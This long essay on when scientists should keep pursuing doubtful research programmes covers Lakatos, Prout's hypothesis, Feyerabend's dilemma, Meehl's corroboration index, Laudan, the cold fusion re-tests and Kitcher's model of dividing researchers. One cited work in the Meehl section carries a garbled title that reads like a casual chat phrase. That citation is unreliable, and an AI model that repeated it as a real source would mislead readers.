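In a story Lakatos invented to explain progress, a planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling on it, and works out where to look. Telescopes find nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the small planet, and calculates where the cloud must be. A satellite finds no cloud, so he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. He never doubts Newton's laws, yet each of his explanations predicts something new that other people can check. Declaring the planet an exception would also have saved the laws, but it would have predicted nothing.

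A programme makes theoretical progress when each new version predicts something the previous version did not. It makes empirical progress when observations confirm some of these predictions. Lakatos says in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that theoretical progress has to be continuous but empirical progress can be intermittent, because a good programme may go through a long run of failures before a prediction is confirmed. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive. Otherwise it is degenerating, because its supporters have stopped predicting new facts or their new predictions keep failing.

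Lakatos's favourite example of a degenerating research programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country. When living standards rose and the revolution came in Russia, Marxists added explanations after the event.

Theoretical progress does not guarantee that a prediction will be confirmed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he had predicted. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they named Vulcan, for decades, but it does not exist. Both proposals took the same form within the same programme, so nobody could have known from their form which planet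 was real.

### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's main example of a programme that scientists gave up too readily began in 1815. The English physician William Prout suggested in an anonymous paper that all elements are compounds of hydrogen, so their atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Carbon (about 12), nitrogen (14) and oxygen (16) fitted well, but chlorine (about 35.5) did not.

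Prout knew of such exceptions and blamed impure samples, so his followers set out to purify the elements and improved the methods of purification along the way. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas worked on the problem for years, grew tired of it, and concluded in 1860 that the hypothesis had no foundation. The Swiss chemist Jean Charles de Marignac replied that Stas's measurements might be perfectly exact but the methods behind them still imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He then proposed new ways of sorting the atoms, but the theories behind them were wrong.

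Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and their colleagues found the solution after 1910, while studying radioactivity. They realised that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in chemical reactions. Soddy called these varieties isotopes. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and 24 per cent close to 37, so the average is about 35.5 (0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37).

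Lakatos argued that chlorine alone had never contradicted Prout's hypothesis. The contradiction also depended on the claim that the gas was a single pure element, which chemists believed because it had been through all the standard purifying procedures. So two theories were in conflict, one about atomic weights and one about purification, and chemists rejected the wrong one. Lakatos thought there had never been any reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

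That verdict is too generous to Prout, who was only partly vindicated. He was right that atoms are built from a common set of parts, but those parts are not hydrogen atoms. An atom of chlorine-35 is nearly 1 per cent lighter than 35 hydrogen atoms, because nuclei lose mass when they form. About half of its nucleus consists of neutrons, which ordinary hydrogen atoms do not contain.

The programme does fairly well on test (d), whether people had reason to expect success. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the known atomic weights lay so close to whole numbers that the odds against coincidence were about a thousand to one. The programme does badly on test (c), since chemical purification could never have separated atoms that are chemically alike. Lakatos complained that Prout's followers lacked the courage and imagination to build powerful centrifuges, which can separate atoms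 by weight. But Jesse Beams did not manage this for chlorine until the 1930s, using a rotor spinning in a vacuum, and nobody could have built his machine in 1860.

Lakatos also accepted that most scientists will leave a programme in trouble and join one that offers "cheaper successes". He did not object to their leaving, but he did object to treating the abandoned idea as refuted for good.

### Zahar's revision of novelty

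At first Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if the fact was not yet known and no rival programme predicted it. The return of Halley's comet in 1758 qualified, since only Newton's theory could have given the date. But the definition excluded general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory allows, because astronomers had known about the discrepancy since 1859. Physicists regard that explanation as one of the great successes of Einstein's theory.

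Elie Zahar, who wrote a paper on Copernicus with Lakatos, proposed that a fact no rival predicts also counts as novel if it was already known, as long as the hard core was not devised to explain it. Lakatos accepted this revision, and the two described Mercury's orbit as an unintended by-product of Einstein's work.

The revision is sensible, since a theory deserves little credit for fitting facts it was built to fit. But applying the revision requires knowing what the theory's author was trying to explain. Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 he tested an earlier version of his theory against that orbit and got the wrong answer. Whether he "devised" the final theory to explain the orbit depends on how strictly one takes the word.

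The choice of definition would also have changed the verdict on continental drift in 1926. Under the original definition, almost nothing counted in drift's favour, because Wegener's evidence consisted of known facts and his one bold new prediction, the speed of Greenland, was failing. Under Zahar's, the traces of ancient climates counted, because Wegener had come to them later and supporters of fixed continents explained them poorly. The fit of the coastlines still did not count, since he had started from it.

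### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher and close friend of Lakatos, dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to him as a "fellow-anarchist". The joke summed up a serious argument about whether Lakatos's standards require scientists to leave degenerating programmes.

1. If they do, scientists will kill some programmes that would have recovered, as Prout's did. Lakatos had criticised Popper for exactly this fault.
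2. If they do not, scientists may stay with any programme for as long as they like, and the standards forbid nothing.

A time limit does not help, because any cut-off would be arbitrary. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" (quoted in Farrell 1998, *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*). Atomism needed far longer than most people would have allowed it. Lakatos had also urged critics to be lenient with new programmes, which often start out with many problems and few successes. Feyerabend pointed out that the same argument applies to an old programme going through a bad period.

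Lakatos answered that his standards appraise how well a programme is doing at present and do not advise anyone on what to do about it. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if its supporters openly record its results and admit which predictions have failed and how long it has been since they made a new one.

He did not keep to this position. In a 1971 essay he wrote that scientists could continue with degenerating programmes mostly in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them funding. Farrell observes that a pure theory of appraisal supports neither "should". Refusing scientists funding is at least as forceful as advising them to stop. Farrell also doubts that anyone can separate appraisal from advice, because scientists who know how their colleagues will appraise a theory will consider that before spending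 years on it.

Feyerabend had been sending Lakatos drafts of the argument for about six years when Lakatos died. In the surviving letters, Lakatos cheerfully threatens to demolish Feyerabend but doesn't develop a reply. Motterlini (2002) draws on Lakatos's private papers in *Reconstructing Lakatos* and concludes that Lakatos ended up limiting his standards to describing the past.

Feyerabend opposed universal rules, but he allowed that it is often good policy to act as if they existed. Musgrave (1978), in *Evidential Support, Falsification, Heuristics, and Anarchism*, took him to mean that any research programme is as good as any other, which Farrell thinks is a misreading.

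The dilemma is a good argument against any rule that divides programmes into those scientists must abandon and those they may keep. It is weaker against advice that comes in degrees. A poor record can be a reason to give a programme fewer resources without being a reason to give it none, especially if one separates accepting a theory from pursuing it, as the philosopher Larry Laudan later did.

### Musgrave's advice to the community

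In 1976 Musgrave tried to derive advice for scientists from Lakatos's appraisals of research programmes. In Farrell's summary, Musgrave conceded that philosophers cannot tell an individual scientist which programme to join, but held that they can advise the scientific community to have most of its members work on the programme that looks best and fewer on the degenerating one. Farrell's reason for keeping some scientists on the degenerating programme is that appraisals may be mistaken, and if everyone followed them, nobody would find out what the other programmes could do.

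This proposal avoids both halves of the dilemma. A degenerating programme keeps a small staff, so it can recover. The proposal also rules out putting most of a community's people on such a programme.

However, the proposal does not settle how large the minority should be or who should belong to it. A scientist told that most people should work elsewhere can always choose to join the minority. The advice is more useful to a foundation, which funds many projects and can divide effort among them, although it still needs a way to decide the proportions. Philosophers also disagree about whether the step from appraisal to advice is valid. Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice" examines his deductive argument for it and reports that Lakatos and his colleague John Worrall both denied that methodologies give advice. Musgrave seems unsure that he succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry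 he co-wrote mentions his attempt and then calls Feyerabend's dilemma "still, very much, an open problem".

Lakatos's approach is also hard to apply when no programme in a field is doing well. In 1968 he wrote that scientists must not eliminate a theory until they have accepted a better one. According to the Stanford entry, he probably did not hold this view consistently, since he seemed willing to give up Marxism without a replacement. If every programme is degenerating, comparing their records will show which is the least bad but not whether any deserves support.

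### The IQ debate as a test of foresight

One application of Lakatos's standards to a live dispute quickly went wrong. Psychologists were arguing about why some groups score higher on average than others in intelligence tests. The environmental programme attributed the differences to upbringing, schooling and other circumstances, and the hereditarian programme to genes. Urbach (1974), in *Progress and degeneration in the 'IQ debate' (I)*, written with Lakatos's active help, concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival. The journal later printed replies, including Tizard (1976), *Progress and Degeneration in the ‘IQ Debate’*.

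In 1987 James Flynn published test results from fourteen countries showing that average scores had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. The higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, so genes could not explain the difference. According to the Stanford entry, the environmental programme was "spectacularly vindicated" only thirteen years after Lakatos and Urbach had condemned it.

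Flynn's data showed that the environment can produce differences as large as the disputed gaps between groups living at the same time, which hereditarians had thought implausible. The data did not identify the cause of any particular gap. The environmental programme had not predicted the rise, so under Lakatos's original definition the discovery helped it less than it hurt the hereditarian programme.

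If Lakatos always allowed for comebacks, as his defenders can say, then neither outcome would have counted against his method, which is the second half of Feyerabend's dilemma. Urbach may have described the evidence correctly in 1974, but a funder who cut off environmental research because of that description would still have made a mistake. One reversal doesn't show how often such verdicts fail, especially one that people remember because it was so embarrassing.

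### Carnap and work that makes no predictions

Mathematics and philosophy do not predict observations, so Lakatos needed another standard for them. He developed it in an essay on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to build an inductive logic, a set of rules for calculating how strongly evidence confirms a scientific theory.

Carnap soon ran into a difficulty with scientific laws. In the simplest case, his system of 1950 gives the same answers as Laplace's old rule for predicting the next sunrise. If something has happened on all n occasions so far, the probability that it will also happen on the next m occasions is

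(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 successes, the probability that the next trial will succeed is 99.9 per cent, but the probability that the next million will all succeed is only 0.1 per cent. That probability approaches zero as the number of future trials increases. A law covers every future case, so in an infinite universe no amount of evidence gives it a probability above zero. Carnap responded by asking instead how likely the law was to hold in the next instance.

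Lakatos thought that research programmes typically drift from their original problem, as Carnap's did. Carnap and his followers set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories, but they ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. They seemed to be advancing because each problem they solved raised new ones to work on. Lakatos welcomed a change of problem if the new problem was more interesting than the old one. He thought a programme was degenerating if its members turned to less interesting problems, and in the extreme case solved only "those which one has oneself created while trying to solve the original problem".

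This criterion depends heavily on who decides what is interesting. Popper's supposed refutations of Carnap had all failed, and most philosophers of the time thought Carnap had won the argument. Lakatos wanted to reverse that verdict. His judgement also missed the work of Ray Solomonoff, who had studied under Carnap and in 1964 published a general theory of prediction that computer scientists still use in the theory of machine learning. Someone judging Carnap's programme by the urn papers alone would not have expected this theory.

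Some alignment research is also mathematical or conceptual. To apply Lakatos's criterion to it, a reviewer would begin with the problem as the researchers first stated it, list the problems they have solved since, and ask whether each solution helps with the original problem or with another that people outside the programme care about.

Suppose a group wants to know whether an AI system will accept correction. The group represents the system with a simple mathematical model, finds that the model gives absurd results when it reasons about itself, and spends five years fixing the problem. This is progress if the repaired model lets the group conclude something new about real systems or about a more realistic model. If it leads only to more theorems about the repaired model, the group is in the position Lakatos thought Carnap was in.

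A research programme can reasonably start with an unrealistic model if its members know how the model is wrong and in what order to correct it, as Newton did when he treated planets as points. A funder can ask the members of a theoretical programme to list their unrealistic assumptions and the order in which they plan to remove them, then check a few years later which are gone. Programmes that have removed none may still be worth supporting, but their members should be able to explain the delay.

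### Meehl's score

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who admired both Popper and Lakatos, worked out how to turn the record of a programme that makes predictions into a number. He worried that theories in his own field passed tests too easily. *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026) quotes his 1967 observation that better experiments make tests harder to pass for theories in physics but easier for theories in psychology. Physicists usually predict a particular value, so a more precise measurement leaves less room for error. Psychologists often predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so a large enough study will nearly always find a difference, and even a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time.

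*Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarises Meehl's answer, from a paper of 1990. When a prediction fails, it is worth saving the theory only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that succeeded. Meehl's index, which *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains, measures this record. Let S be the range of values that people would consider plausible without the theory, I the width of the range that the theory allows, and D the distance by which the observation falls outside that range. The score for one test is

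C = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

The first bracket rewards accuracy and the second rewards risk. A programme's record is the average of C over all its tests. In these invented examples, the plausible values run from 0 to 100 and the observed value is 50:

| Prediction | Accuracy | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 10 and 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Between 48 and 52 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Between 38 and 42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

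A precise prediction that narrowly misses scores far higher than a vague one that comes true. This seems right, since a theory that comes so close is probably partly right. It also fits Lakatos's view that scientists need not abandon a programme because a prediction failed.

The weak point is S, the range of plausible values. Wegener's figure for the speed of Greenland, 20 metres a year, was about a thousand times too high. He scores almost nothing if the plausible range is 0 to 20 metres a year, but 0.9 if it is 0 to 200. Someone with no stake in the programme should therefore set the range before the result comes in. The average score also means little for a programme that its researchers dropped after two or three tests.

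A score of this kind would at least make Lakatos's method testable. Historians could choose a date, score many programmes on what they had predicted by then, and see whether those with high scores did better over the following decades. Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta‐Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions*, proposed similar statistical studies of science. Nobody seems to have done one on abandoned programmes, so it is unknown whether a good early record makes a later revival more likely to succeed.

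## Reasons to pursue an idea one does not believe

A scientist can think that an idea is probably false and still have good reason to work on it. In the 1970s Larry Laudan separated the decision to accept a theory from the decision to pursue it. How much an idea merits further work, called its pursuit-worthiness, depends partly on who would do the work and why. *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, proposes as a general pattern that it is rational for someone to pursue an idea if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals. A chemist who needs to publish within two years and a foundation that wants cheap energy can therefore disagree about whether to pursue an idea without either being wrong.

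### Laudan's rule

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan compared research traditions, which are much like Lakatos's research programmes. As *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* explains, he judged a tradition's adequacy by how effectively its theories solve problems. He thought scientists should accept the most adequate tradition, but he had a different rule for pursuit. As Von Eckardt (1990) states it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, which criticises the rule, it is rational to pursue a tradition that has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals.

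Suppose an old tradition has solved 200 problems in a century but now solves one a year, while a new one has solved 12 in three years. Laudan would say that scientists should accept the old tradition but can rationally pursue the new one, which is solving problems faster. This distinction explains how new theories get started, since they nearly always begin with less evidence than the theories they might replace.

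The rule favours young ideas, because researchers usually solve the easiest problems first. It also favours popular ideas, because more researchers solve more problems. A dropped idea has a current rate of zero because nobody is working on it. Counting problems solved per researcher would not help, since that gives zero divided by zero. Using the rate from just before people left is not much better, because slow progress is often why they left. That rate also stays the same however much conditions improve. The perceptron's record from 1966, for example, would have been no better in 1986, although by Sejnowski's estimate computing had become about ten thousand times cheaper.

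Laudan's rule gives no reason to revive a dormant idea, but it does not forbid doing so, because he did not say that pursuing slower traditions is irrational.

### Cost, coherence and promise

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had treated the choice of what to test as a question of economy. He thought that even an unlikely hypothesis could deserve to go first if testing it was cheap. Daniel McKaughan and Rune Nyrup are among the philosophers who have since developed this approach. In a simple version, a test is worth running if

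p × q × V + K > C

Here p is the probability that the idea is right, q is the chance that the test would detect this, and V is the value of finding out. K is the value of anything else the researchers learn, including from a negative result, and C is the cost. A dormant idea can be worth pursuing because none of these quantities depends on how fast anyone is working on it now, although someone has to estimate the quantities.

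Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, look at the idea's content instead. They ask whether it is consistent, whether its claims are closely connected, how much it could explain, and whether it comes with a programme for further work. These indicate its "potential coherence". Continental drift would have done fairly well on these criteria around 1930, since it explained several kinds of evidence together and suggested where to look for more. One can judge most of this from old papers, so the account suits dormant ideas better than Laudan's does.

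*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) begins with Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers, which went against a well-known 1954 study suggesting that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Fleisher argues that the two doctors were still right to pursue their theory, because some features of a theory are reasons to work on it without being much evidence for it. The clearest such feature is testability. Most testable theories are false, but researchers learn something from a good test either way. Another is a useful analogy that suggests new predictions, such as picturing gas molecules as billiard balls.

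Fleisher thinks these reasons belong to inquiry itself and are not merely practical. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher David Thorstad holds instead that belief has special norms but inquiry has none, and that people should judge inquiry by all their reasons together. A funder can count both kinds of reason without settling this dispute. The bigger difficulty is that thousands of ideas are testable, so a funder cannot use testability to decide which to test first.

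Jamie Shaw, drawing on Feyerabend, doubts that philosophers can justify even minimal standards for which ideas are worth pursuing, though Shaw allows that standards may make research more efficient in some settings. The doubt deserves to be taken seriously because showing that a standard works would require comparing ideas that meet it with ideas that fail it, and researchers have seldom pursued the ideas that fail far enough to know how they would have turned out. But funders cannot pay for everything, so without explicit standards they will use unstated ones.

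### The 1989 claim

Cold fusion is a hard test for these accounts because most physicists think it is false, but it would be very valuable if true. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. They had passed electricity through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported more heat than the electricity and any chemical reaction could explain.

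Atomic nuclei repel each other, so fusion normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. When two deuterium nuclei do fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. Producing a watt of heat this way would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill someone standing beside the apparatus within an hour or so. Fleischmann and Pons had detected far fewer neutrons than the heat they claimed would require.

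Most laboratories that tried the cold fusion experiment found nothing. On 1 May, scientists from the California Institute of Technology attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society, and in November a US Department of Energy panel recommended against special funding. A year after the announcement, the editor of *Nature* wrote a farewell to cold fusion, and a colleague at the journal wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended it sooner.

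*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) argues that scientists made up their minds about cold fusion too fast. Most early replication teams had no full description of the experiment, so they could not repeat it exactly. Fleischmann and Pons reportedly said that only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes gave extra heat, but a famous failed replication at MIT tested just one. At those rates, a laboratory would have needed between 11 and 22 electrodes for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

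Messinger and Metzler work on cold fusion themselves, and their paper openly takes a side. Their point about numbers is still correct. But Fleischmann had advised one of the teams that found nothing, the one at Britain's Harwell laboratory. The 1989 panel also noticed that supporters could blame any failure on unknown conditions. That makes the claim hard to refute but also, on Fleisher's account, less worth pursuing, because researchers learn so little from a negative result.

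### Price's reputation trap

The philosopher Huw Price has argued for years that fear for their reputations keeps scientists from testing ideas like cold fusion. In an *Aeon* essay quoted in Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap*, he writes that people outside the reputation trap "won't go near it, for fear of falling in", while those inside cannot argue their way out because nobody respects them enough to listen. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) extends the point to warnings of catastrophe, which scientists may also dismiss because they sound eccentric.

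The full argument, which relies on a principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas, runs roughly as follows:

1. The more harmful a mistake would be, the surer people should be before they ignore the risk of making it. Emergency doctors, for example, examine many healthy people so as not to miss a heart attack.
2. Wrongly dismissing a cheap and clean source of energy would be very harmful.
3. So scientists should have dismissed cold fusion only if they had strong evidence against it.
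4. Their evidence was weaker than that, and ridicule then discouraged people from collecting more.

Excluding cold fusion from mainstream physics may have lowered the field's standards and given outsiders a better reason to avoid it. In December 1993 the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi told colleagues in Rome about new experiments that seemed to answer the main criticisms. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist who was there, wrote that they listened politely but "did not hear what Franco was saying". Goodstein also noticed that supporters, feeling besieged, rarely criticised one another, which let poor work flourish.

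Messinger and colleagues complain that the 1989 panel looked for convincing evidence that cold fusion was real instead of convincing evidence that it wasn't. The complaint is a little harsh, because the panel also supported modest funding for careful experiments. A second review in 2004 recommended that agencies consider well-designed proposals, but researchers in the field said money remained as scarce as before. If little work followed the two reviews, the field's reputation is a plausible explanation, though a shortage of good proposals would also explain it.

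The weakness is in the second step. Anyone can lower the bar for their own idea by promising more, and the inventor of a perpetual motion machine promises more than Fleischmann did. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how likely the idea is to be right, however large the promised benefit. Price's *Aeon* essay relied heavily on Andrea Rossi, an Italian inventor who claimed to get large amounts of heat from nickel powder and hydrogen. Researchers were about to test claims of that kind.

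### Google's re-test

In 2015 Google began funding a re-examination of cold fusion. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that the project cost $10 million and involved about 30 people. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, was one of the leaders. The team worked so quietly that even some members of his research group did not know about the project. It published its results in *Nature* in 2019.

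| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium gives extra heat once it holds about 0.875 hydrogen atoms per metal atom | Several dozen attempts to load it beyond the usual 0.7 | Passed the threshold only twice |
| Nickel powder gives extra heat when heated with hydrogen | 420 samples over 16 months | No extra heat |
| Pulses of deuterium ions make palladium produce tritium, a product of fusion | Runs lasting up to several weeks | No extra tritium |

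For the nickel tests, the team built heat-measuring devices (calorimeters) that could work at up to 1,200 °C. It usually ran each experiment in four identical calorimeters, which gave it a 98 per cent chance of detecting excess heat of about 10 per cent. The results are strong evidence against the nickel claims, at least under the conditions tested. The palladium results are much weaker evidence, because the team could rarely create the conditions in which the effect was supposed to appear.

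Messinger and colleagues object that the team did not truly repeat the earlier experiments, because nobody had recorded the procedures in enough detail. That is probably true, but it is a reason to doubt the idea as well as the test. If supporters cannot specify what would produce the effect, a funder has little reason to pay for another attempt.

The project also had useful by-products. The team found an error in earlier calibrations that had made palladium seem to hold more hydrogen than it did, and it released its calorimeter designs. It also learned that hydrogen tends to enter palladium nanoparticles at their corners, which may help chemists who work on energy storage and catalysts.

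### The 2025 experiment

Some of this work led to a new fusion experiment. In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Berlinguette traces part of its design to the team's studies of how hydrogen enters and leaves palladium films. The reactor fires deuterium ions at one side of a piece of palladium, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. An electrochemical cell like the one used in 1989 pushes more deuterium into the other side. According to the University of British Columbia, one volt has the same effect as about 800 atmospheres of pressure.

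The results appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by 15 per cent, because the extra deuterium gave the incoming ions more nuclei to hit. The preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, gives an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. According to Nature Asia, the output was about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input.

The experiment showed that electrochemistry can increase fusion that an ion beam has already started. It did not show that fusion happens without a beam, or that palladium cells give off unexplained heat, as Fleischmann and Pons had claimed. Its use of their method does not partly vindicate them either, because chemists had been loading palladium with hydrogen this way long before 1989. Berlinguette's team was vindicated, as Ball writes in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, but only in expecting that hydrogen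 in palladium would lead to interesting science.

Other researchers have since used slower ions. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* describes experiments with palladium and titanium foils, and Marlin, in *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter*, reports fusion up to a quintillion times faster than between bare nuclei. The rate for bare nuclei at such energies is almost zero, so fusion can still be rare after such an increase. These experiments also differ from cold fusion because even the slowest collisions had about ten thousand times the energy typical at room temperature.

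### Whether the re-test was worth ten million dollars

Laudan's rule would have given Google no reason to look at cold fusion in 2015, since the field had no agreed successes. Šešelja and Straßer's standards would not have supported cold fusion much either, because it conflicted with nuclear physics and had no accepted theory. The case for Google's project depends on expected value.

Suppose that cold fusion, if real, would be worth $1 trillion, and that a $10 million project would have a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. If we ignore its by-products, the project is worth funding when the probability that cold fusion is real exceeds 1 in 10,000. Someone who puts that probability at 1 in 1,000 thinks the idea is almost certainly false but should still fund the project, because the expected gain is $100 million. At one in a billion, the expected gain is only $100, and the by-products would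 have to justify nearly all of the cost.

The physicist Frank Close, who took part in early attempts to reproduce the 1989 experiment, said he would withdraw his money from anyone who invested it in cold fusion. He could say this and still accept Price's principle if he thought cold fusion was unlikely enough. Nobody can reliably tell whether its chances are 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, so the by-products matter more than they might seem to.

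By 2019 Google's cold fusion project had produced 12 papers at more than $800,000 each, which is expensive for academic chemistry. Google might have got as much by funding research on hydrogen in metals directly. The team replied that without cold fusion it might never have studied some of these materials. The negative result on nickel was also useful, because investors were putting money into similar devices. These benefits made the project a reasonable bet even for someone nearly sure that cold fusion was false.

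The case for repeating the nickel experiment is much weaker. If a test has a 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a negative result cuts the odds of that effect about fiftyfold, so someone who had put the claim at 1 in 1,000 should now put it at about 1 in 50,000. The calorimeters also already exist, so testing another 420 samples would cost less, but researchers would learn very little from it about measuring heat.

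## How much effort to keep on unfashionable ideas

Musgrave advised scientific communities to keep a minority of their members on a programme that is doing badly, but did not say how large it should be. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed how one might calculate it. He imagined that an experiment in 1787 lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist always worked on the more probable theory, they would all have switched theories at once. Although each chemist's choice would have been sensible, it would have been foolish for chemistry as a whole to stop testing a theory that still had almost an even chance of being right.

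Kitcher thought the same about continental drift. Geology was better off because Alexander du Toit kept working on the idea, even if the objections from physics made this an unreasonable choice for du Toit himself.

### Dividing 100 researchers

Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem, and that at most one of the approaches can work. If n of them work on the favourite and m on the weaker approach, the chances of success are

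0.8(1 − e^(−kn)) and 0.1(1 − e^(−km)), where n + m = 100

The ceilings, 0.8 and 0.1, are the chances of success each approach would have with unlimited staff. The number k measures how quickly extra researchers bring an approach close to its ceiling. At k = 0.05, each new researcher closes about 5 per cent of the remaining gap.

The overall chance of success is highest when one more researcher would raise it equally on either approach. Another researcher raises it by about 0.8ke^(−kn) on the favourite and 0.1ke^(−km) on the weaker approach. Setting these equal gives n − m = (ln 8)/k, or about 2.08/k. At k = 0.05 the difference is about 42 people, so 71 should work on the favourite and 29 on the weaker approach. At k = 0.02 the difference would be 104, which is more than the whole workforce of 100, so everyone should work on the favourite.

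| k | Best number on the weaker approach | Chance of success if everyone backs the favourite | Chance with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 80.0% | 89.6% |
| 0.05 | 29 | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 69.2% | 69.2% |

The answer changes because it depends on how fast returns diminish. At k = 0.05, the hundredth person on the favourite adds only 0.03 percentage points to its chance of success, while the first person on the weaker approach adds about half a point. At k = 0.02, even the hundredth person adds more on the favourite than the first would on the weaker approach, so everyone should work on the favourite. If that field grew to 200 researchers, 48 of them should work on the weaker approach. Large fields should therefore put a larger share of their people on unfashionable work than small ones.

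Many dropped ideas have much less than a one-in-ten chance. With a ceiling of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weaker approach should get about six people at k = 0.05. With a ceiling below about 0.005, it should get none.

The benefit also depends heavily on the assumption that the two approaches exclude each other. The weaker approach is then good insurance, because there is a 0.2 probability that the favourite cannot work, and in that case the weaker one has an even chance of being right. If the approaches were independent, so that both might work, the best number of people to put on the weaker one at k = 0.05 would fall to 14. Moving those 14 people would raise the chance of success only from 79.5 to 80.0 per cent. Kitcher notes that dropping the assumption gives qualitatively similar conclusions, but in this example it removes most of the gain. A minority is most useful when it works on something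 that could succeed if the majority's basic assumption is wrong.

Some approaches also need a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's second version of the model, the chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then quickly, then slowly again. If an approach needs 40 people to reach its maximum chance of success, four people give it less than 3 per cent of that chance. A funder with several such ideas may do better to staff one properly than to give each a token grant.

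Kitcher hoped that ambition would divide scientists among methods without anyone planning it. If a prize goes to one of the people using the winning method, a scientist may prefer a less crowded method because fewer people share its chances. This can work when a few people can realise most of a method's potential, but it fails in the example with k = 0.05. Nobody leaves the favourite, because each of the 100 people on it has a 0.79 per cent chance of the prize, while the first to leave would have a 0.49 per cent chance.

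Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg make a more general criticism, summarised in the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. They found that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes models like Kitcher's behave quite differently, so we cannot use them to show that competition for credit divides scientists well between approaches. A funder who wants people to work on a weaker approach will probably have to pay them to do it.

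### Whether scientists should share less

The researchers in Kitcher's model know how likely each approach is to succeed. Real researchers have to learn this, often only while somebody is working on the approach. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) studied how this learning can go wrong.

Suppose doctors know an old treatment works 50 per cent of the time. A new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they don't know this. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment currently seems better, then revises that opinion using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. A run of bad luck can persuade all of them to give up the new treatment. After that nobody collects data on it, so nobody discovers the mistake.

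Zollman simulated small groups of such doctors. When every doctor saw all the results, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse treatment. When the doctors were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, unlucky results influenced fewer doctors at once, and some kept using the new treatment long enough to show that it was better. These groups benefited from what Zollman later called "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to produce evidence and then ends. *Better than best* (Wu 2024) used a different kind of model and found that group members who copy a randomly chosen better solution can outperform members who always copy the best one.

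In the model, sharing less helps only in a narrow range of conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with different numbers. For ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

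Isolation therefore helps when groups are small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that these are odd circumstances for withholding data. They suggest that scientists should share everything while some of them stubbornly keep testing the option that looks worse, or that the whole community should demand more evidence before deciding. This is better advice because it keeps the less popular option under study without hiding results from anyone. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters little on easy problems, and also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups solve search problems.

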